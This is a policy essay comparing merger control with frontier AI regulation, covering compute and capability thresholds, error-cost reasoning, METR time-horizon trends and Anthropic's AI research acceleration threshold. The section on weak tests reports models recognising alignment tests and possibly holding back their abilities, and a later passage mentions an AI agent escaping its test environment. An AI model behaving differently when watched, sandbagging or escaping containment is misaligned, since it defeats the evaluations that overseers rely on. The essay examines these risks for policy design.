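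*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by using a technology. A firm that gains more than society from success, or suffers less from failure, wants to expand too fast, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to be careful, so the regulator doesn't need to push it. They also show that no other policy with this guarantee will still look right to the regulator later.

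Their model has one firm and assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, so it fits AI systems that are deeply embedded or have published weights better than it fits a recent hosted system. It strengthens the case for moving in steps, which a merger authority can seldom do.

### Harm that nobody can stop

The case for approval in the worked example depended on being able to stop the activity after a year. Suppose instead that the full harm of 80 would occur all at once in the first year. Approving is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 80, or −8, even if the developer could withdraw the model at no cost. Waiting for the test is still worth 18 − c. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, easy withdrawal is no longer a reason to release first and review later.

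The regulator then depends on the test, which has to be better when the harm would be greater. Suppose the earlier test that is right four times in five lasts a year. The probability that a model is good and passes is 0.48, and such a model yields 30 over the next three years, so the expected gain is 14.4. The probability that a model is harmful and passes is 0.08. If it would do 180 of harm, the expected loss is also 14.4, and the policy has no net benefit even before subtracting the cost of the test. To break even before that cost, the test can pass no more than 2% of harmful models if the harm would be 1,800, and no more than 0.2% if it would be 18,000.

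Harm from AI can also spread in ways that a price rise doesn't. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many products rely on the same model, so a small defect can appear in all of them at once. They compare early restrictions on AI with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The case for closing borders can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the disease has spread.

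The pandemic comparison supports early action only for harms that spread. Many of the harms AI might cause, such as poor advice or job losses in one industry, build up gradually and leave time to respond. For those, the merger approach of measuring effects and then correcting course still makes sense. A regulator should sort risks by whether anyone could stop the harm once it started, rather than set one level of caution for the whole technology.

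### Few models, and a frontier that moves

American authorities see thousands of mergers a year, and economists have studied enough of them to estimate how strict the agencies are. A few companies produce a few frontier models a year. Nobody can estimate a threshold's error rate from such a small sample, and the models differ from one another more than hospital mergers or grocery chain mergers do. Kolt and colleagues describe how new abilities can appear suddenly as developers scale up. For example, earlier models had solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%.

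In *A Moving Target*, a commentary on AI policy, Leicht argues that governments don't yet know enough to write comprehensive rules. The EU began drafting its AI Act around specific uses of AI, then added provisions for general-purpose models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers then began improving results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, so the new provisions fit poorly too. Merger law had a similar problem when the market test misled American courts about hospitals, but hospitals changed slowly enough for the FTC to find and fix the error.

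Leicht favors starting with measures that stay useful however the technology develops, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protection, rather than waiting for proof. Statistics on jobs or growth could arrive after a sudden jump in AI ability, when it would be too late to act. He also doubts that lawmakers can write good rules that take effect only when a model passes a set test, because the tests are still crude.

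Regulators could learn from frontier AI even with few cases, because a single hosted model produces records of millions of uses, while a merger produces only one path of prices. Developers would have to share those records, which would reveal much more about common harms than about rare or catastrophic ones. The merger evidence therefore supports reviewing past decisions about AI, but regulators will have to learn more from each case and less from averages across cases.

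### Rivals who don't wait

Delaying a frontier AI model may simply let another developer release a similar one first, whereas blocking a merger between two American hospitals doesn't lead two hospitals in another country to merge instead.

Suppose again that all 80 of the harm would arrive at once, and that a foreign company has probability r of releasing an equally harmful model during the test year. Testing is then worth 18 − 32r − c, where c is the cost of the test, while approving immediately is still worth −8. If the test is free, waiting is better unless the chance of a foreign release exceeds about 80%. If the test costs 10, that threshold falls to 50%. Rivalry weakens the case for delay, but immediate approval becomes the better choice only when a rival is likely to cause the same harm anyway. This calculation leaves out what a country might lose by falling behind.

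Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. The paper models three companies racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. Gan estimates that this transition takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common limit on research, with a probability of about 4%.

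These results depend on Gan's inputs, and the 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between policies is more informative. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than under a common rule. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan expects it won't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

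Companies may hold back without any rule if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both are exposed to disaster. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide what their models can do, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each hoping the other will stop first.

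Merger control deals with hidden information by requiring companies to notify the regulator of mergers. A similar duty to report unreleased AI models would inform the regulator and give each company some assurance about the others.

A rival also limits how long a regulator can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator could promise both to delay development by no more than that year and to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17.2 months of research with all of a company's computing power. The deadline allows 30 months,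 the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

The same paper suggests that a pause may sacrifice less value than it seems to. Computing power keeps growing while a company waits, doubling every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or customers. At the assumed productivity, learning for 7.5 months before resuming development reduces the value customers get from five years' service by about 4%. Merging companies gain nothing like this from a delay. But the saving doesn't stop a rival, so a long pause still needs an agreement that covers the rival too.

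### Whether platform mergers are a good guide

Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier draw a direct lesson from Facebook's purchase of Instagram. They warn that regulators are about to let large AI companies buy up their future competitors. They float a presumption against purchases by dominant AI firms, which would require the buyer to show that a deal won't harm consumers. Approvals could also include clauses that force a sale if the market later becomes too concentrated. They don't endorse every proposal, but they argue that the buyer should bear the uncertainty, since it knows more than the public does.

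Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), an article from an economic consultancy, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and recommends studying markets before acting. It accepts that authorities probably did too little about digital platforms, but says this shows nothing about the danger of doing too much about AI. It argues that AI markets are young and hard to define, and that putting generative AI into search results may only look like a repeat of earlier cases. It adds that later intervention can be quick if authorities use temporary orders while they investigate. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses a more hands-off position, "permissionless innovation", under which governments would mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

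Skrmetti and Frazier have the better case on purchases of young AI companies. Young companies are the hardest for merger authorities to assess, and late break-ups often fail. But blocking such purchases would do little about dangerous abilities, which a company can develop without buying anyone. The Instagram case is about who owns a technology, so it only weakly supports stopping a model on safety grounds.

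Compass Lexecon is right that a record of misses can't measure false alarms. But a held-back AI model, unlike a blocked merger, still exists. The developer and outside experts can keep testing it, and if it turns out to be safe, the regulator can allow its release and estimate what was lost through the delay. Postponing a release is therefore the kind of decision Collingridge advised, one whose mistakes people can discover and correct. A ban on training leaves no model to test, so a regulator who stopped development at that stage would have as much trouble detecting its false alarms as a merger authority does.

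## Choosing the signal and the level for a capability threshold

A regulator who wants to hold back dangerous AI models needs a rule that identifies them before anyone gets hurt. Merger law screens deals with a size threshold for reporting and a presumption of harm based on market concentration. AI laws and company policies use similar signals, such as the computing power that went into a model, its developer's size, and its test results.

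### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold ten times higher, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why lawmakers chose compute as the signal. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The results followed "scaling laws", so developers could roughly forecast a model's performance from the compute and data they used, and regulators could estimate its capability before training began. Only a few companies could afford enough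 chips and electricity, which made them easy to find.

Compute plays roughly the same role in AI regulation as market concentration does in merger review. An official can calculate either one easily and in advance, but neither measures harm directly. Both also serve as rebuttable presumptions. Merging companies can try to show that their deal is harmless despite the concentration, and an AI developer can argue to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. A mistake at this stage usually leads to an unnecessary investigation, so a crude signal is good enough.

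Economists have compared changes in market concentration with what happened to prices after completed mergers, and increases in concentration help predict price rises. There is no comparable record of harmful and harmless AI models, so nobody can say whether 10²⁵ operations of training compute is a better threshold than 10²⁴ or 10²⁶.

### How reasoning models weakened the signal

Caputo argued in 2025 that the link between pretraining and ability was weakening. Good training text was running short, and several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. They turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their ability comes from compute used while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. The AI Act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo thought regulators would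 have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover the new methods. The Act also regulates models, although some of the danger may come from systems that combine a model with tools and let it act for hours.

Later evidence supports this. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. A regulator who tracked only compute would therefore have missed the speedup.

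A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose that they need only a third as much each year. After three years, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can do what once took 2.7 × 10²⁶, so a model just under the EU threshold would be more capable than one just over the American order's threshold was at the start. Meanwhile, spending on compute grows, so a growing number of unremarkable models cross the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date, but each update depends on somebody noticing that the old number no longer works.

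In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". Officials would examine every model above the compute threshold but would not presume that models below it are safe.

### The size of the developer

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to verify, and the rule spares universities and start-ups the paperwork. But the revenue threshold has the same weakness as the size threshold for reporting mergers. Among American drug deals, the ones too small to report raised prices most. Likewise, a small company can rent computers or build on another developer's published model, and its product may be as dangerous as a large company's.

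Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) from expert advisers after he vetoed an earlier safety bill. The report found thresholds based on general features of the developer, such as size, mostly undesirable, and preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. That preference seems right for dangers that come from a particular model. A threshold on the developer is more useful for dangers that arise inside the company, where many models, thousands of staff and a large stock of computers work together. One example is AI that speeds up AI research, which may not be visible in any single model.

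### Tests of what a model can do

Toh and Jain rank three ways of estimating a model's ability. Compute is the cheapest and crudest, followed by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Dangerous-capability evaluations are the most expensive and accurate. They check, for example, how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Toh and Jain want these evaluations to dominate decisions about the most powerful models.

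They would also consider how independently a system acts, what it is for, and how much damage a failure could do in its field. They would then put the system in the highest tier that any of the four measures indicates. This catches more dangerous systems but raises more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 10% of harmless systems and misses 30% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent, the four together miss fewer than 1% of dangerous systems but wrongly flag 34% of harmless ones. In practice the errors will overlap, because a developer that hides one warning sign may hide others.

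| Signal | Merger counterpart | When it is available | How it misses danger | How it raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Market concentration | Before training | Ability comes from reasoning, tools or better methods | A weak or old model used a lot of compute |
| Size of developer | Value of the deal | At any time | A small firm has a capable model | A large firm's models are harmless |
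| Tests of ability | Simulation and in-depth investigation | During or after training | The test is weak, or the model holds back | The test is easier than the real task |

Tests become more expensive as models improve, because a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Two people would have to attempt each task to measure how long it really takes. That is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

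### How likely harm must be before a regulator acts

Suppose that restricting a harmless model costs society C, and failing to restrict a dangerous one costs L, each compared with the correct decision. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it costs (1 − p) × C on average, and leaving it alone costs p × L. Restricting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act if the probability of serious harm is above |
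|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% |
| 1 : 19 | 5% |
| 1 : 99 | 1% |

A standard of "more likely than not" is therefore right only if the two mistakes cost the same. In the earlier example of a small app with a one-in-five chance of becoming a strong rival, approving the merger would risk £500 million to save £40 million. The authority should have acted on any chance above 8%, but the legal standard prevented it from acting even though the chance was 20%.

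Of the models exactly at a 5% threshold, 19 in 20 are harmless, so a regulator who follows the rule perfectly will still restrict many models that would have done no damage. Those false alarms would not show that the threshold was too low.

Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too, since nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do. But the regulator doesn't need a precise figure. If the probability of serious harm is 10%, restricting the model is right whenever a miss would do more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and that may be obvious.

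The ratio also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. If it can withdraw a hosted model quickly, it can limit most misuse, so a miss might be only three times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 25%. Nobody can recall published weights, so a miss there might be 19 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 5%. A regulator who estimates a 10% chance of danger should then let the developer host the model but not publish its weights. This distinction holds only for harms that take time to build up.

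### When the test is weak

A regulator never sees the true probability of harm, only test results and its own starting expectation. The formula from the model of merger agencies combines the two, giving the test results a weight, w, that rises with the uncertainty in the starting expectation (σₚ) and falls with the typical error in the results (σₑ).

Suppose testers score a dangerous ability on a scale where a true value of 70 is the level of concern. The regulator expects a true value of 60, with a σₚ of 10, based on the model's compute and its predecessors' results. If these quantities follow bell curves, the chance that the model is above 70 is 16% before any test. The table shows how a test changes that chance.

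| Typical test error (σₑ) | Weight on the test (w) | Chance of being above 70 if the model scores 75 | Chance if it scores 55 | Highest score that brings the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 0.1% | 63 |
| 10 | 50% | 36% | 4% | 57 |
| 20 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 36 |

A score of 55 on an accurate test all but rules out danger, but the same score on a poor test leaves an 11% chance of it, so a regulator whose threshold is 5% should still restrict the model. Weak evidence here leads the regulator to discount reassuring findings about a worrying model, whereas in the merger model it led agencies to discount alarming findings about ordinary-looking deals. The developer can escape the restriction by paying for a better test, much as merging companies can rebut a presumption with better evidence.

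Compute therefore remains useful after testing has begun, because it helps set the starting expectation. That expectation may be unreliable, since it rests on few models and abilities sometimes jump. If σₚ is 20 instead of 10, the estimated chance before testing that a model is above 70 rises from 16% to 31%, and the test result should get more weight.

The formula assumes that tests are as likely to overstate ability as to understate it, which is getting harder to defend. Testers may not find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment, published in November 2026, in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting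 looked fake or a task looked like bait. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

These findings mostly undermine tests of behavior. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily hide its abilities, but a regulator who suspects that it is hiding them should correct the score before using it. If scores fall 10 points short on average, a score of 55 becomes 65. With a typical error of 10 points, this correction raises the estimated chance that the model is above the level of concern from 4% to 14%.

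### Leaving time to respond

A threshold set at the level of concern goes off too late, because the model keeps improving while the developer and the regulator prepare. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If stronger security, new safeguards or a new rule takes nine months to put in place, ability grows in the meantime by a factor of

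2^(9 / 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

If the worry is a model that can complete 100-hour tasks, the trigger has to be at about 18 hours to leave time for a nine-month response. Public models had already reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks in November. At the assumed pace of progress, they would reach 100 hours in less than seven months, before the response could be finished.

| Time needed to respond | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 1.8 months |
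|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |

Preparing a response in advance lets a regulator set a higher threshold. If the response takes three months instead of nine, the trigger for the 100-hour worry can rise from 18 hours to 56, and fewer harmless models will set it off. Faster progress requires a lower threshold. If AI research speeds up enough to halve the doubling time, a nine-month response would need a trigger at about 3 hours, which public models passed long ago.

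The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With that margin, horizons would grow between about 4.8-fold and 6.9-fold in nine months. The estimated horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. An error that large equals more than four months of progress, and a regulator who wants to allow for it would lower the trigger from 18 hours to about 8.

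Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length, as the lead-time calculation requires.

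A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble the activities that would be dangerous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress. Part of the gap may arise because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, which real work often lacks.

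METR found a similar divide in its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

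A regulator should measure the doubling time of the ability it is worried about, rather than rely on the doubling time for software. Breaking into a computer network is similar to the software tasks used in benchmarks, since the attack either works or fails. Growing a pathogen in a laboratory involves physical skills and slow feedback, so the doubling time for that ability may be much longer, though nobody has measured it well.

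### How Anthropic called its research threshold

The best-documented threshold decision so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company treats this as a risk because a system that could build its own successor might make it easier for people to lose control. It also reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

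*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, meaning as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

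In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier risk report, which had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before it was fully automated, and recommended tracking metrics that give earlier warning.

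In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been met by then.

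METR's main study appeared on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

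If the error in the main estimate is roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true pace had more than doubled. By the error-cost rule, a company facing a 40% chance should hold off only if a false alarm would do at least two-thirds as much harm as a miss. It should therefore have mattered very little whether the best estimate was 1.9, 1.97 or 2.0. The public wording in August presented a close call as "not yet", as if the probability were a measurement.

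Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing. In its October 26 filing it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had published its judgment, made with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the announcement was about the company as a whole, so a rule that tested one model at a time would not have been triggered.

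Was November too late? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She also argues that a doubling in overall progress implies a much bigger change inside the company:

- Progress depends on better methods as well as on more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
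- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

These steps depend on simple assumptions, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times. If she is even roughly right, researchers would be working several times faster before the pace of overall progress doubled, so a threshold on their speed would give earlier warning than one on overall progress.

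Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to another delay. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when analysts included recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Anyone who could see only released models would have noticed the increase later, which supports requiring developers to report unreleased models.

Acting on expectations reduces openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models, which outsiders cannot check without seeing them, whereas they could in principle check a benchmark score. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

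Merger authorities also publish decisions with the companies' secrets removed, but they have read the full documents, can demand more and can stop the deal. METR could only publish, and Anthropic decided what METR had to leave out. However, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. That makes its review much better than none, particularly since AI companies have provided most of what the public knows about these risks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

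A company preparing to sell shares may want to impress investors with its speed, or to avoid alarming regulators. These possible motives don't prove that Anthropic misjudged anything, but the WhatsApp case showed how badly an authority can err when it relies on a company's own account of what is technically possible. Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign tiers, because developers who classify themselves lack outside checks and because thresholds written into statute are slow and coarse.

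### Biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, a lower one for help with known types of weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in his review of Mythos 5.2, but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

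When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. This follows the logic of the 5% rule, under which precautions can be justified even if a model is probably not dangerous.

Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested models of that generation directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. If the result carries over to Opus 4 and to people with worse intentions, the stricter safeguards may have turned out to be a false alarm, though adopting them could still have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew at the time.

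The trial shows how long good evidence takes to produce. It appeared in February 2026, more than half a year after the models it tested came out. By then developers had released stronger models, and the trial could provide only indirect evidence about them.

### How much evidence to wait for

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can appear quickly, so governments may have to weigh a risk before much evidence about it exists. This is Collingridge's dilemma, made harder by speed. Capability thresholds are one proposed solution, because they let a government agree on a response in advance and act only when specific evidence appears.

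*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued that policy should draw on simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as well as on harm that has already occurred. One of its cases was tobacco, whose makers knew more about the risks than they told the public. The report recommended disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

Some critics think that even a careful demand for evidence favors delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, notes that opponents of regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence. They argue that AI regulation should first produce evidence, since the companies that would face restrictions control most of it. Anthropic's redactions illustrate their point, although the company gave a reason for them unrelated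 to avoiding regulation.

Other critics fear acting too soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and they would rather make institutions better able to withstand attacks and accidents. This is a good argument about harms that depend on wide use, such as fraud or lost jobs, but it is less convincing about faster research inside a company, which needs no outside customers.

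The error-cost rule makes part of this dispute more precise. Someone who wants 95% certainty before restricting a model is implicitly treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that ratio for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, although it could be reasonable for a model whose worst likely failure is giving wrong answers to homework questions. Someone who asks for "strong evidence" without giving a ratio is also choosing one, but readers can't tell what it is.

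Waiting for evidence is still useful if the evidence arrives quickly enough. A three-month test that can show a model is safe prevents a false alarm, and time horizons lengthen 1.8-fold in the meantime. Over a two-year wait for a settled scientific answer, they would lengthen about a hundredfold (6.7 doublings). A duty to report test results and unreleased models is such a small burden that even a 1% chance of serious harm can justify it, so the argument over evidence matters mainly for restrictions that would keep a useful model from the public.

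## What to do at the threshold and how to review the decision later

When a model crosses a capability threshold, someone still has to choose a response. A merger authority can clear a deal, block it or impose a remedy. An AI regulator has more options, because the developer controls who can use a hosted model and can change that within hours. The main options, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, are disclosure, independent testing, staged release, delay and a halt to training.

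### Five measures and what they cost

Disclosure means the developer reports its test results, safety plans and accidents. If the alarm was false, the developer loses some staff time and perhaps a few trade secrets. If the model is dangerous, disclosure does not directly prevent harm, but it lets other people prepare or step in sooner. A government can repeal the duty at any time, but nobody can take back information once it is public, so developers should send the most sensitive findings, such as a new way of breaking into computer systems, to the regulator in confidence.

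In independent testing, outsiders examine the model before release. A false alarm means losing their fee and perhaps a few weeks. If the danger is real, they may find something the developer missed or preferred not to report.

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of vetted users and widens access as evidence comes in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first. Staging delays everyone else's access unnecessarily if the model is harmless, but if it is dangerous, fewer people can misuse it and the developer can switch it off. Developers cannot stage access this way once they publish a model's weights.

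Delay keeps a finished model away from all outside users. The regulator can end the delay at any time, but users cannot recover the months of lost access, and a rival may win the developer's customers. If the danger is real, delay prevents every harm that depends on outside use and gives the developer time to build safeguards.

A halt stops training, or stops the company's own staff from using the model. It is the only one of the five that deals with dangers inside the company, such as theft or an AI agent that escapes from its test environment. A short halt is easy to reverse, because the developer can save the partly trained model and resume later. A long one is harder to reverse, because staff may have left and the chips may be out of date. A false alarm is also harder to discover after a halt than after a delay.

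The error-cost rule shows when each step is worth taking. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm if the developer released it normally. The figures below are invented, and each row includes the measures above it.

| Measure | Cost if the model is harmless | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Worth adding if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $1 million | $0.1 billion | 1% |
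| Independent testing | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Staged release | $150 million | $4 billion | 4% |
| Six-month delay | $600 million | $7 billion | 13% |
| Six-month halt | $1.5 billion | $9 billion | 31% |

For example, delaying a model instead of staging its release adds $450 million to the cost of a false alarm and prevents another $3 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 450 / (450 + 3,000), or 13%. A regulator who puts that chance at 10% should therefore choose a staged release.

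A staged release helps less if a single user could cause most of the harm, as with a biological weapon. If it prevented only $1.5 billion of harm instead of $4 billion, it would never be the best choice, and the regulator should go straight from testing to delay once the chance of danger passed about 9%.

Some companies have already tied particular measures to particular thresholds. METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy had two levels. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. The companies can rewrite these promises, and all twelve policies had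 a procedure for doing so.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

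A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies that sign it must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and check their own capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

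| Law | Before harm | After harm or a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model | Report serious incidents; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
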